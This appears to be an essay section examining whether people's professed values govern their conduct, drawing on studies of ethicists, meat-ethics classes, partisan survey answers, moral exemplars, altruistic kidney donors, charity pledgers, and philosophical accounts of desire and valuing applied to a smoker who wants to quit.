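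### Why do ethicists resemble their colleagues?

Schwitzgebel's explanation is that most people aim to be about as morally good as their peers, rather than simply morally good. He calls this aiming for moral mediocrity. An ethicist who becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong still has decent peers who eat it. She may conclude that everyone, herself included, behaves somewhat worse than she had thought, and keep eating meat.

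If he is right, ethicists who condemn meat should give it up more often when their colleagues do. The German result might be an example, if vegetarianism had become common among ethicists there, but nobody has tested this. On his explanation, someone who matches her peers is acting largely on a drive to protect her standing or sense of belonging, and the arguments she accepts mainly affect how she judges people.

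Others think reflection changes ethicists' opinions to fit their conduct. The voting records fit this view well. Ethicists voted as often as everyone else, but their opinions about the duty to vote correlated at .36 with how often they voted, compared with .01 for professors outside philosophy. The pattern reverses for charity, where opinions correlated with reported giving at .33 among ethicists and .62 among professors outside philosophy. Across all measures, the correlations were .20 for ethicists, .24 for other philosophers and .16 for other professors, with no detectable difference between the groups. Training also doesn't seem to make philosophers' judgments especially firm, since the order of the questions still affects them.

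Another possibility is that reflection improves some choices and supplies excuses for others, so the effects cancel out. Or ethicists might have behaved worse than average without reflection. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias has suggested that philosophy may have changed professors as much as it ever will while they were still students. That could explain why ethicists behave like other philosophers, who took similar courses, but it explains less well why they behave like chemists.

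### A class on eating meat

If Nahmias is right, researchers should study students. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer describe an experiment on 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside. Singer, the best-known philosophical advocate of vegetarianism, and Cokelet predicted that teaching students about the ethics of eating meat would change what they bought, while Schwitzgebel predicted no detectable effect.

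About half of the students read an essay by the philosopher James Rachels, which argues that enjoying the taste of meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They discussed it for 50 minutes and could also watch a film. The others did the same with an essay by Singer on charity. The researchers obtained receipts for 13,642 campus food purchases that 495 of the students made in the weeks before and after the class.

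*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2021) describes a follow-up in which every class discussed meat, but only about half of the groups saw a film with footage from factory farms. The researchers had receipts for 113 of these students and compared their purchases with those of 226 students who weren't taking the courses. The table gives the share of purchases of at least $4.99, roughly the price of a meal, that contained meat.

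| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First study: discussed meat | 52% | 45% |
| First study: discussed charity | 52% | 52% |
| Follow-up: discussed meat and saw the film | 51% | 37% |
| Follow-up: discussed meat, no film | 50% | 47% |
| Follow-up: not in the courses | 52% | 53% |

In the first study, students bought meat about one-eighth less often than they otherwise would have. Among the students with enough receipts to judge, only one seemed to have become a vegetarian after the class, so most of the decline came from many students eating a little less meat. The effect showed no sign of fading over several weeks.

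This is rare causal evidence that an argument can change what people do outside the classroom, but it has weaknesses. Assignment to the groups was only partly random. The researchers also gave students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, but students used only about a third of them. In both groups, 10 percent of those who used a voucher bought a vegetarian or vegan item, so the researchers detected no effect, though with so few vouchers used they could have missed a small one. In the follow-up, the decline among students who saw no film was not statistically significant for purchases of this size, and it was barely significant when the researchers counted all purchases.

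It also isn't clear that the argument worked by changing what students believed. In the first study, 43 percent of those who discussed meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29 percent of the others. But students' opinions correlated at only −.13 with the share of their purchases that contained meat. In the follow-up, the film did not change opinions more than discussion alone did, although meat purchases fell further among students who saw it. With so few students in each group, that difference may be due to chance. Alternatively, the footage may have made meat less appetizing without changing students' opinions.

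Students probably influenced one another too. At the end of each class in the follow-up, the instructor left the room and students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Between 5 and 79 percent pledged, depending on the class. In one class, a student announced a plan to pledge, which seemed to encourage others. This fits Schwitzgebel's account, because students whose classmates suddenly take vegetarianism seriously get a new idea of what their peers are like, while a professor's colleagues stay the same.

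Other experiments have had mixed results. Andrew Jalil and colleagues taught economics students about the climate effects of meat and the health benefits of eating less of it. In the first year, the share of the students' meals containing meat fell from about 58 to 54 percent, then drifted back up. The team later analyzed more than 100,000 meals over three years and estimated a reduction of 5.6 percentage points, with no sign of reversal. But students who ate less meat for their health weren't acting on a moral commitment. *Changing Hearts and Plates* reports a trial in which a pamphlet asking students to give up meat for the animals' sake had no significant overall effect on their purchases over two academic years.

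Arguments can also fail to persuade. Students in the first Riverside study who had read Singer's essay against spending on luxuries were less likely than the others to say they planned to avoid such spending (d = −0.25). Perhaps the essay annoyed them or made them realize how much they would have to give up.

### How many people have an ideology?

A political ideology should affect much of a person's life, because it gives her reasons for positions on issues such as taxes, schools and wars. In 1964 the American political scientist Philip Converse argued that most citizens don't have one. He used University of Michigan political surveys, which included repeated interviews with some Americans between 1956 and 1960. Only about 2.5 percent of respondents clearly relied on ideas such as liberalism and conservatism when they evaluated the parties, and another 9 percent used such ideas more loosely.

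Converse also measured how well a person's position on one issue predicted their position on another, which he called constraint. On domestic issues, the average association was .53 among candidates for Congress and .23 among the public, on a scale where 0 means no association. Many citizens' opinions didn't last. On a typical issue, about 65 percent of people took the same side in successive interviews, and 50 percent would have done so by chance. If everyone either had a fixed opinion or answered at random, that result would mean only 30 percent had a fixed opinion, because 30 percent plus half of the remaining 70 makes 65.

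On Converse's account, most people's political commitments would fail the extension test, because someone who sees no connection between taxes and housing can't extend her ideology from one to the other. But his measurements were crude. In 1975 Christopher Achen argued that much of the apparent instability in people's opinions came from vague survey questions. In 2008 Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder averaged people's answers to many questions about the same broad area, such as the government's role in the economy. People's positions then looked much more stable, and predicted their votes nearly as well as their party loyalty did. As with religious attitudes and behavior, consistency is easier to see in combined measures than in single answers. Even so, a stable opinion about the economy that determines how someone votes every few years may affect little else she does.

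### Do partisans believe what they say?

Many Americans are much more firmly attached to a party than to an ideology, and they often answer factual questions in ways that favor their party. John Bullock, Alan Gerber, Seth Hill and Gregory Huber tested whether people believe these answers. In an experiment published in 2015, they asked factual questions, such as how the economy had changed under a particular president, and told some participants that correct answers would improve their chances of winning a gift card. The prize cut the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half. In a second experiment, they also paid a smaller amount for answering "don't know", and the gap shrank by about 80 percent.

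Without the payment, then, many participants were probably showing support for their party or hiding that they didn't know the answer. Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration and Donald Trump's in 2017. About 15 percent of Trump voters said the photograph of Trump's visibly smaller crowd showed more people, compared with 2 percent of Hillary Clinton's voters.

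Paying partisans for correct answers may not reveal what they believe, because they may give whatever answer they expect the researchers to accept. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar found that most of the partisan gap remained when they paid people to be accurate. How much of the gap is display rather than belief therefore depends on the questions and the payments.

Spending is better evidence than quiz answers of whether political beliefs affect conduct. Atif Mian, Amir Sufi and Nasim Khoshkhou found that after the 2008 and 2016 presidential elections, supporters of the winning party became much more optimistic about the economy and supporters of the losing party became less optimistic. Yet they found no detectable partisan shift in household spending in data on car purchases and credit cards. Some people may have answered the surveys to show support for their party. Others may have been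 sincere but not confident enough in their optimism to buy a car.

### How much do climate researchers fly?

Climate researchers know better than almost anyone what flying does to the climate. In a survey of about 1,400 academics in many countries, published in 2020 by Lorraine Whitmarsh and colleagues, climate researchers reported about five flights a year, including private trips, compared with four for other researchers. Among full professors, climate researchers reported nine and others eight. Climate researchers were also more likely to have tried to cut their flying or offset the emissions. Seth Wynes and colleagues used travel records instead of self-reports at the University of British Columbia, and found that academics who studied sustainability produced about the same emissions from flying as those who didn't.

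A person can study the climate without professing a commitment to fly less. Climate researchers also have more reason than many academics to travel for fieldwork, and some may think their research will prevent more emissions than their flights cause. They could be right, but those who enjoy conferences would also want to believe this. A cleaner test would be to let them attend a conference by video, with the same credit as attending in person, and see whether they still flew. The career benefit of flying is uncertain for academics in general. Wynes and colleagues found no relation between how much academics flew and how often others cited their work, after adjusting for field and career length, although those who flew more were better paid.

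### Commitments that people refuse to sell

Most of the commitments discussed so far weaken when keeping them requires more sacrifice. Conflict researchers use the term "sacred values" for commitments that people refuse to trade for money or other material benefits. If a value is sacred, offering someone more money to give it up should make them angrier. Ruth would then find the property developer's second, higher offer more insulting than the first.

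In a study published in 2007, the psychologist Jeremy Ginges, the anthropologist Scott Atran and colleagues described hypothetical peace deals to Jewish settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students. Each deal required the participant's side to give up something important, such as land or the right of refugees to return. Participants who had said that no benefit could justify giving it up became angrier and more supportive of violence when the deal also offered money. They objected less when the other side also gave up something sacred to it. The other participants found the deal more acceptable when it included money.

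People who were only exaggerating the price of land would probably not resent a better offer. But the deals were hypothetical, so people lost nothing by refusing the money. Each side in a conflict also has a reason to sound unwilling to compromise. Much of the research on sacred values similarly measures what people say they would do, including how far they would go to defend a value.

There is some reason to doubt people who call a value absolute. In 2000, Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner asked such people to think of cases in which the benefits of violating the value might be great enough to justify it, and many then stopped treating it as absolute. In a study published in 2012, Gregory Berns and colleagues offered participants up to $100 to sign a statement that contradicted something they believed, for instance about God. Participants refused to sell some of their beliefs at any price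 offered. They gave up real money, though only a small amount, and signing would have had few consequences beyond feeling dishonest.

Atran, Ángel Gómez and colleagues interviewed men fighting the Islamic State on the front line in Iraq and tried to relate what the fighters said about sacrifice to what they had done. The most committed fighters said they would put their values before even their families. These men had already risked their lives, so their words are stronger evidence than a student's answers to a questionnaire. But the researchers interviewed only people who had chosen to fight and stayed, and many were deeply attached to the men beside them. A fighter may hold his position for the cause, for his friends or for both, and these motives are hard to separate in an interview at the front.

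## Are some lives really governed by a chosen project?

Men who volunteer for a front line risk far more for a cause than ethics professors or students in a class on the ethics of eating meat. The averages for professors and students could still hide a few people whose projects govern nearly everything they do. To find such people, psychologists have usually picked people who had already given up a great deal for others, then studied what they were like.

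### Colby and Damon's exemplars

In the 1980s the American psychologists Anne Colby and William Damon asked philosophers, theologians, historians and others to help them define a moral exemplar. They settled on five criteria: a lasting commitment to moral ideals, a habit of acting on them, a willingness to risk one's own interests for them, a tendency to inspire others, and humility. For their 1992 book, *Some Do Care*, Colby and Damon interviewed 23 Americans who met the criteria. According to a review by Spirituality & Practice, the book focuses on five people, including Suzie Valadez, who spent years feeding and clothing thousands of poor Mexicans and getting them medical care, and Jack Coleman, a college president who later ran an inn in Vermont.

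The exemplars also took a test of moral reasoning devised by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, in which researchers sort people's answers to dilemmas into stages. Kohlberg thought that people progress from obeying authority to applying general principles of justice. About half of the exemplars reasoned at the middle stages, as most adults do, and appealed mainly to other people's expectations or the law. So a person can live as Valadez did without elaborate moral reasoning. Such reasoning doesn't seem to be enough to make someone live that way either, since the ethics professors do it for a living and behave much like their colleagues.

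Few of the exemplars described a struggle. Many denied that they had been brave and said they felt they had no real choice, which is how Williams thought a committed person sees her project. Most also saw no conflict between their own good and the cause. The psychologist Lawrence Walker, in *Moral Exemplarity*, describes this as an exceptional merger of self and morality.

This merger makes the cost test harder to apply. If Valadez wanted nothing more than to work among the poor, her years there were less of a sacrifice for her than they would have been for someone else. Her drives may also have come to serve the project, since a person who wants respect can get it by running a mission. We can still measure the money or comfort she gave up, but we can't assume that she had to overcome a strong desire for either.

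Colby and Damon looked for people who acted on their ideals and risked their own interests for them, so the fact that the 23 exemplars did both is not a finding. The interviews are more informative about what the selection criteria did not specify, such as how the exemplars reasoned and how their commitments began.

Some of those commitments began without a decision to take up a cause. Virginia Durr, another of the five, grew up in segregated Alabama. At Wellesley College in the 1920s, she objected to sharing a dining table with a Black student, and the college told her to accept it or leave. She stayed, largely because she liked being there. Decades later she campaigned against the poll taxes that kept poor and Black Southerners from voting, and in 1955 she and her husband helped get Rosa Parks out of jail. Colby and Damon think exemplars' goals often changed this way, through years of contact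 with people who asked a little more of them each time.

### Volunteers and rescuers

Colby and Damon had no comparison group, so they couldn't tell which of the exemplars' qualities were unusual. *Moral Personality Exemplified* (Walker, 2006) describes a study that added one. Walker and Jeremy Frimer recruited 50 Canadians who had received national awards, half for years of volunteering and half for risking their lives to save someone. They also recruited 50 people of similar backgrounds who had no award. Everyone filled in personality questionnaires, listed personal goals and told their life story in an interview. Stage of moral reasoning did little to predict who had an award, while the personality measures greatly improved the prediction.

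Walker and Frimer published the full results in 2007. Of 14 measures, seven came from the questionnaires and lists of goals, and none differed significantly between award winners and the others. The other seven came from the life stories, and all differed significantly. Award winners mentioned almost three times as many people who had helped them when they were young. They were also much more likely to describe something good coming out of a bad event. At the usual threshold for significance, chance alone would produce fewer than one difference on average among 14 measures, so it doesn't explain seven.

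The award itself might explain some of these differences. Someone just honored by the country for kindness has a reason to look back for the people who made her kind. Walker argues that an award would change people's questionnaire answers more easily than their deeper life stories, so differences in the stories point to character they had before the award. That seems doubtful, since people readily revise their life stories, and we have seen students misremember opinions they held only a week earlier. Interviews before the award, or with volunteers nobody had honored, would be better evidence.

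The volunteers were also more nurturing than the rescuers and told more optimistic stories. That makes sense, because someone can pull a stranger from a river without a life project, whereas volunteers keep returning for years. Walker and Frimer also noticed, though they weren't looking for it, that an unusual number of the volunteers had lost a child. For some of them, service may have begun as a way of living with grief.

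Their best-known finding concerns two motives, advancing one's own interests and advancing other people's. Dunlop, Walker and Matsuba write that in most people the two are in tension and self-interest usually prevails, but that some people further their own interests by helping others. To test this, Frimer and colleagues compared how often the two motives appeared together in interviews with the 25 volunteers and 25 of the controls. The volunteers linked the motives more often than chance would predict, and the controls did not. For example, if 40 of the 100 passages in a volunteer's interview mention her own achievement or influence and 30 mention helping others, about 12 would mention both if the motives were unrelated (0.4 × 0.3 × 100). If 20 mention both, she links the motives more than chance would predict.

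But a passage that mentions both motives could describe using influence to help people or helping people in order to gain influence. Frimer's team therefore studied speeches and interviews by famous leaders whom social scientists had rated for moral character, and coded which motive served the other. Highly rated leaders, such as Nelson Mandela and Mother Teresa, talked about power and achievement mostly as means of helping others, while poorly rated ones, such as Hitler, talked about power as a means to more power.

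However, speeches show what leaders profess, so the study shows how admired people talk, not whether they act accordingly. The highly rated group included Aung San Suu Kyi of Myanmar, who had spent years under house arrest for opposing its military rulers. In 2019, seven years after the study appeared, she defended her country at the International Court of Justice against the charge of genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority.

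Samuel and Pearl Oliner's *The Altruistic Personality* (1988) is the largest study of people who took a serious risk for others. The Oliners interviewed 406 people who had rescued Jews in Nazi-occupied Europe and 126 people from the same places who hadn't. They judged that about 11 percent of the rescuers had first acted mainly on principle. About half had responded to the expectations of a group, such as a church or a resistance network, and the rest mainly to the suffering of the person in front of them.

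About two thirds of the rescuers acted after someone asked them to. Federico Varese and Meir Yaish reanalyzed the interviews in 2000 and found that nearly everyone who was asked agreed. The sample exaggerates that rate, because the Oliners set out to find rescuers, and someone who had turned a family away might not admit it. Still, many people with the same sympathies may never have become rescuers because nobody asked them.

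### Giving a kidney to a stranger

A few hundred Americans a year give a kidney to someone they have never met. They are not paid, and they accept surgery, weeks of recovery and a very small risk of death. In a study published in 2014, the psychologist Abigail Marsh and colleagues compared 19 such donors with 20 similar people. The donors were better at recognizing fear in photographs of faces. Their right amygdala, a brain region involved in responding to fear, was about 8 percent larger on average and reacted more strongly to those faces. Marsh had expected this because people with psychopathic traits, who tend to be indifferent to others' distress, show the opposite pattern.

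In a later study by Kruti Vekaria, Marsh and others, participants chose between keeping a sum and sharing money with someone at a given social distance, N, where 1 is the person closest to them and 100 is someone they barely know. Most people give up less as N grows, roughly according to v = V / (1 + kN), where v is the amount a person gives up, V is the amount they would give up at a distance of zero, and k measures how steeply their generosity falls. If V is $80, someone with a k of 0.05 would give up $76 for the person closest to them and $13 for a near stranger, while someone with a k of 0.01 would give up $79 and $40. Kidney donors' generosity fell less with distance than other people's did, so they seem unusual mainly in how they treat people they don't know.

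In 2023 Shawn Rhoads, Marsh and colleagues compared controls with six kinds of altruist, including bone marrow donors, aid workers and people who had risked their lives in rescues. They found the same flatter curve in the altruists, who also scored higher on honesty and humility. The result on generosity is therefore fairly solid, though most of this research comes from Marsh's laboratory and participants chose among modest sums. The brain results come from only a few dozen donors.

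The researchers met all these people after they had already acted. A donor who has spent two years telling friends that strangers matter may answer questions about strangers differently than before. Giving a kidney is less likely to have enlarged anyone's amygdala, so that difference, if real, may have come first. Transplant centers could settle much of this by testing everyone who asks about donating, then comparing those who donate with those who don't.

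Marsh reports that many donors decided almost as soon as they learned that such a donation was possible, and saw nothing remarkable in it. If so, the trait came before any project, and some donors never had a project. A person can give a kidney because a newspaper article moved her, then return to her usual life. Circumstances matter too, since Marsh and Kristin Brethel-Haurwitz found more of these donations in American states where people report greater well-being.

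### Zell Kravinsky and Julia Wise

Zell Kravinsky's project of giving to others overrode his own comfort and his family's wishes. He made a fortune in real estate near Philadelphia and gave away almost all of it, about $45 million. In 2003 he also gave a kidney to a woman he didn't know. He told Ian Parker, who wrote about him in *The New Yorker* in 2004, that the operation carried a 1 in 4,000 risk of death, so refusing would have meant valuing his own life at 4,000 times a stranger's. His wife opposed the donation, and he went to the hospital without telling her, which badly strained their marriage.

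His arithmetic was loose, because a patient on dialysis may live for years without a transplant, so a kidney gives her extra years rather than a whole life. Even so, it would be strange for a mere excuse to lead to surgery. He gave interviews afterward, so a wish for admiration may have helped motivate him, but a multimillionaire has easier ways to be admired. He also passed the extension test to an alarming degree, since he talked of giving away his other kidney.

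*Strangers Drowning* (2015), Larissa MacFarquhar's book about people who sacrifice a great deal to devote themselves to others, profiles Julia Wise, an American social worker. From an early age, Wise thought it wrong to have so much when others had so little. She and her husband, the programmer Jeff Kaufman, joined effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, and went on to give away about half their income in many years.

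Wise once wanted a candy apple that cost about $4, then cried because the same money could have gone toward a bed net to protect a child from malaria. Unlike Ruth, who never connected her apartment with poverty, Wise made that connection over a snack. In response, the couple set aside money for personal spending that they could not donate, so buying a treat no longer reduced their giving.

Wise also wanted children. For a time she believed that having them would be wrong, because the money could save other people's children, and the thought made her miserable. The couple eventually had a daughter, and later more children. They reasoned that parents can still give, and that a life she couldn't bear would be hard to keep up. The donations that Kaufman lists on his website stayed high after their daughter was born. Their reasoning could still have been an excuse for doing what she wanted, and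 one decision can't settle the matter, but someone who had begun looking for excuses would probably have found others. Wise's project seems to have governed her spending, though she made an exception for one very strong desire.

### Pledging a tenth

About 10,000 people have made a smaller version of the same commitment by joining Giving What We Can, which the philosopher Toby Ord founded in Oxford in 2009. Members pledge to give at least 10 percent of their income to effective charities until they retire. The pledge is a specific rule, and members can have their names published, so it has some of the features that seem to help believers keep religious rules.

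In its early years, Giving What We Can estimated that roughly 6 percent of members left or stopped responding each year. If that rate held, about 54 percent would remain after ten years and 16 percent after thirty. The rate may well fall, because the least committed probably leave first, but few pledges are old enough to test this.

The organization's evaluation of its work from 2020 to 2022 looks more encouraging. Average recorded giving per pledger did not decline with the number of years since the pledge. Fewer people recorded donations as time passed, but those who did recorded larger ones, enough to make up the difference.

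The average donation per pledger can rise even if many pledgers stop giving. Suppose 100 people pledge and each gives $5,000 in the first year. Five years later, 60 of them record $8,500 each and the others record nothing. The average has risen to $5,100, although 40 people may have stopped. The organization also reported that fewer than 1 percent of its donors accounted for about half of all the money recorded, so a few rich members can determine the average.

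The records have other weaknesses. Members enter their own donations, and Giving What We Can generally can't check their incomes, so it usually can't confirm that a member gave a tenth. Some people give without recording it, so a gap in the records doesn't always mean that someone has lapsed. To estimate how much the pledge changes, the organization asks members what they would have given without it, and people often answer hypothetical questions like this inaccurately. A better study would choose 200 people at random from everyone who pledged in one year and ask them for donation receipts and evidence of income, trying as hard to reach those who had fallen out of contact as the rest.

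Even with those caveats, the figures suggest that a large minority of pledgers, and perhaps a majority, give substantial sums for at least several years. That is far more than most people give, but many pledgers may have been generous already. Comparing people who moved from Giving What We Can's trial pledge to its full pledge with people who didn't wouldn't separate the effect of the full pledge from the generosity that led them to take it.

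### The people who gave up

Colby and Damon studied people who had already acted, as did Walker and Marsh. Suppose 10,000 young people decide to devote their lives to the poor, and 50 of them are still doing so thirty years later. A psychologist who interviewed those 50 would hear about lasting commitment in every interview. She would hear the same if 5,000 had kept going. She can learn from the interviews how often people who acted had a project, but to judge how well projects govern behavior, she needs to know how often people with a project go on to act.

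Damon and Colby (2013) argue in *Why a true account of human development requires exemplar research* that studies of the general population make morality look irrational, self-interested and controlled from outside, and that researchers who study only such samples will have an incomplete picture of how people develop. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that nobody lives by a project. A single case like Kravinsky's is enough to refute that view, but such people could still be extremely rare.

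The comparison groups don't solve the problem, because the people in them may never have professed the same commitments. The most informative controls would be people who took up the same cause at 20 and had dropped it by 30. Matsuba's *Caring for their community* comes closer to this by starting earlier in life. It compared 40 young adults whom health, social and religious organizations had nominated as moral exemplars with 40 others of the same age, gender, ethnicity and education. Following all 80 into old age would show how many of the exemplars kept up their commitments and whether any of the others took up a cause later.

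### Did reflection create these projects?

In many of these cases, the inclination to help seems to have come before the reasons for it. Most kidney donors never needed an argument, and by the Oliners' count only about one rescuer in nine acted mainly on principle. In 2014 David Rand and Ziv Epstein collected statements by 51 people who had won a Carnegie Medal, an American and Canadian award for risking one's life to save another. Readers of the statements judged that the rescuers had overwhelmingly acted on impulse. But the rescuers were speaking afterward, and people may prefer to say that they didn't hesitate. The sample may also leave out people who stopped to deliberate and so acted too late to win a medal.

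Long commitments are different, because the person has time to think. Frimer argues in *Why be good?* that self-interest and concern for others compete at first and come to support each other as people mature, but that most people never reach that stage. A comparison of age groups fits this, since young adults tended to keep the two motives separate. If the motives merge only after years of service, the project is partly responsible for the merger. Durr's life suggests the same, since she began by wanting to stay at college and ended up with a cause she would have rejected at 18.

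Reflection clearly influenced Wise's giving. Her concern for people with less came early and owed little to argument. But concern alone wouldn't have led her to buy bed nets for children in countries she had never visited, since it usually draws people toward those they can see. She chose bed nets by comparing what different charities achieve. Many people who pledge a tenth to effective charities probably chose their charities in a similar way, and would have given to other causes, or given less, without that reasoning. So in these lives reflection seems to have directed a motive that already existed, and sometimes to have extended its reach.

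To find out how much the original motive matters, researchers could look for people in the general population whose generosity falls as little with distance as the kidney donors' does. Most of them have presumably never given a kidney or pledged a tenth of their income. If many of them took up a cause after hearing a good argument, and few people whose generosity falls at the usual rate did, the disposition would be close to necessary for taking up a cause.

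## When professed values and behavior diverge, which is the real goal?

Kidney donors act on the concern for strangers that they describe, so their goal is easy to identify. A goal is harder to identify when someone's words and conduct conflict. Suppose Leo smokes a pack of cigarettes a day and says he wants to quit. He said so last year too, and he has just bought another pack.

VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues report in *Adult Smoking Cessation* that 28.8 million American adults smoked in 2022. About 68 percent of smokers wanted to quit and 53 percent had tried in the past year, but only about 9 percent had recently succeeded. These are self-reports, and some people probably say they want to quit because they think they should.

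Leo's real goal could be whatever his choices reveal, whatever he endorses when he thinks it over, or even a motive he disowns. Or there may be no single fact about what he really wants.

### The goal his choices reveal

Leo could have kept his money instead of buying cigarettes, so an economist might infer that he prefers to smoke. The economist can also explain Leo's words by supposing that he would like to be a nonsmoker but isn't willing to go through withdrawal, just as many people would like to speak Japanese but not enough to study it. In 1988 Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy defended a theory of this kind, in which addicts take the future harm into account and still judge that their habit suits them best.

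In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected that economists use one ranking of preferences to describe what a person chooses, what is in his interest, how well off he is and what he thinks he should do, even though these can all differ. Leo chooses to smoke, and smoking probably makes this week more pleasant, but quitting is in his interest and he thinks he should do it. Sen thought that anyone who had no use for these distinctions would be a bit of a fool, however consistent his choices were.

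Peter and Schmid (2005) explain in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* that Sen's argument depends on distinguishing self-interest, sympathy and commitment as motives. Suppose Leo always smokes outdoors because his daughter has asthma. If he does this because her coughing upsets him and going outside makes him feel better, he is acting from sympathy. If he does it because he thinks exposing her to smoke would be wrong, and would do it even if it made him no happier, he is acting from commitment. Someone who only watched him step outside couldn't tell which motive he had. But Sen's argument doesn't show that Leo is committed to quitting, since people can also be wrong about their own commitments.

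People's choices can also be a poor guide to what they would want if they weren't making mistakes. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) describes four companies that changed how employees joined the retirement savings plan. When new employees had to sign up, between 25 and 43 percent had joined after six months. When the companies enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, between 86 and 96 percent were in the plan. New employees' wishes can't have changed that much, so many of them must have accepted the default.

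Complexity also affects what people choose. At two firms, letting employees join a savings plan with one preselected savings rate and investment mix raised participation by 10 to 22 percentage points, although they had as many options as before. People also make mistakes through inattention and inexperience. New credit card holders pay about four times as much in fees as experienced ones, but they are unlikely to prefer paying late.

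The most relevant problem for Leo is that people give extra weight to the present. Beshears and colleagues model this with a person who counts what happens now in full and multiplies everything later by a factor β. (The model also has an ordinary discount rate, which they set to zero here.) Suppose β is ½ and quitting on Monday would cause Leo 4 units of discomfort that day and bring a benefit worth 6 on Tuesday. On Sunday, both are in the future, so he values quitting at −½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = 1 and plans to do it. On Monday, the discomfort is immediate, so the value is −4 + ½ × 6 = −1, and he smokes.

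On Sunday, Leo would let someone lock up his cigarettes until Tuesday, but on Monday he would take the key if it were offered. Both are real choices, so we can't tell from revealed preference alone which one shows what he wants. Beshears and colleagues conclude that economists need some further assumption about which preferences should count. Many would favor the Sunday choice because Leo is calmer then, but he is also not yet going through withdrawal.

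There is some evidence against the theory that smokers are simply getting what they want. Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan found in 2005 that higher cigarette taxes in the United States and Canada made people who were likely to smoke report being happier. A tax should make people worse off if they already smoke as much as they want to, but it could help those who would like to smoke less.

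How often people quit smoking is a poor measure of how much they want to. VanFrank and colleagues report that 64 percent of smokers without a high school diploma wanted to quit, compared with 68 percent of those with a graduate degree. Yet only 4 percent of those without a diploma had recently succeeded, compared with 17 percent of those with a graduate degree. The more educated smokers may want to quit more strongly, but they may also have better medical care and less stressful lives.

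### The goal he endorses on reflection

Harry Frankfurt, who argued with Williams about whether people need projects, thought that people differ from animals in caring which of their desires they act on. *Free Will* (Watson 1982) reprints Frankfurt's 1971 essay on this idea alongside Watson's reply. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke, and a second-order desire is a desire about desires. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who wants to feel a craving for a drug to understand his patients, but doesn't want to take it. Someone who wants a particular desire to move him to act has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

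Frankfurt illustrates the idea with three drug addicts who all have an irresistible craving. The unwilling addict wants to act on his desire to abstain, but can't. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, never considers which of his desires he should act on. All three take the drug, so we can't tell them apart by watching them take it. But Frankfurt adds that the willing addict would try to restore his craving if it began to fade. The unwilling addict would presumably be relieved, while the wanton would follow whichever desire was stronger.

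So a drug that dulled Leo's craving would be a good test of what he wants. If he then stopped smoking and was glad, he was an unwilling smoker. If he threw the pills away because he missed wanting a cigarette after dinner, he was at least partly a willing one.

On Frankfurt's account, Leo's real goal is to quit if he wants his wish to quit to be the one that moves him. But it is unclear why a desire should count as Leo's real goal just because it is about another desire. Leo might not care which of his second-order desires wins. If he needs a third-order desire to settle that, he will need a fourth to settle the third, and so on without end. Frankfurt replied that a person can stop the series by identifying himself decisively with one desire, after which no further question arises. Watson thought this was arbitrary. If a decisive commitment makes a desire someone's own, higher-order desires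 are unnecessary. People can also commit themselves directly to a course of action, since they usually ask what is worth doing rather than which of their desires to act on.

Watson distinguishes wanting something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash the racquet into his opponent's face without seeing anything good in doing so. Watson takes a person's values to be the principles and aims that the person would describe "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment" as making up a good and defensible life. Desires can temporarily distort a person's judgment of what is good. If Leo thinks at a party that one cigarette is well worth it, but thought otherwise beforehand and regrets it the next morning, his judgment at the party doesn't represent his values.

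A person can also value something only because he has an appetite for it. Watson notes that a nonsmoker can hardly understand why anyone would end a good meal by inhaling fumes. Leo may therefore value smoking but still judge that his health matters more, and quitting would then be a loss to him. Another smoker might see no value in smoking and want only to be rid of the craving.

On Watson's account, Leo doesn't value something just because he says he does. If he never felt any inclination to quit smoking in suitable circumstances, that would count against his claim to value quitting. His guilt doesn't prove that he values it either, because Watson thinks people can feel guilty about breaking rules they absorbed in childhood and no longer see any reason to follow. If Leo feels guilty only because he absorbed his mother's disapproval, he could smoke without betraying any value of his own.

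Watson concedes a problem for both accounts. The citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions from childhood, might want to have exactly the desires they act on. If other people implanted a person's values, his endorsement of them seems a weak reason to call them his own.

### A motive he disowns

Huckleberry Finn, the hero of Mark Twain's 1884 novel, grows up among people who teach him that slavery is right. While traveling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery, he decides that he ought to turn Jim in and sets off in a canoe to do it. When he meets two slave hunters, he finds that he can't, and he leads them to believe that the man on the raft is his father, who has smallpox.

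The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argue that readers rightly see this act as showing that Huck is a good boy, although it goes against his own judgment. Akrasia is acting against one's own best judgment, and they call cases like this one, where the act is better than the judgment, inverse akrasia. In their view, a motive is more fully a person's own if he holds it deeply and it fits well with his other beliefs and desires. His approval of the motive doesn't settle whether it is his own.

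Arpaly also gives the ordinary example of Emily, a student who believes she should finish a doctorate in chemistry but feels restless and miserable and finally leaves. If the program really doesn't suit her, her unhappiness may be a response to good reasons that she hasn't managed to put into words. *Rational Akrasia* (2009), a blog post on Arpaly's book, reports her view that people are sometimes more rational when they act against their best judgment than when they follow it.

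Leo's wish to quit smoking isn't automatically his real goal. If the craving conflicts with nearly everything else he cares about, Arpaly would have little reason to call the craving the real Leo. But suppose smoking breaks with his oldest friends are the best part of his day, and he says he wants to quit mainly because his employer runs a campaign against smoking. Then smoking may reflect more of what he cares about than his plan to quit does, although smoking might still be a bad idea.

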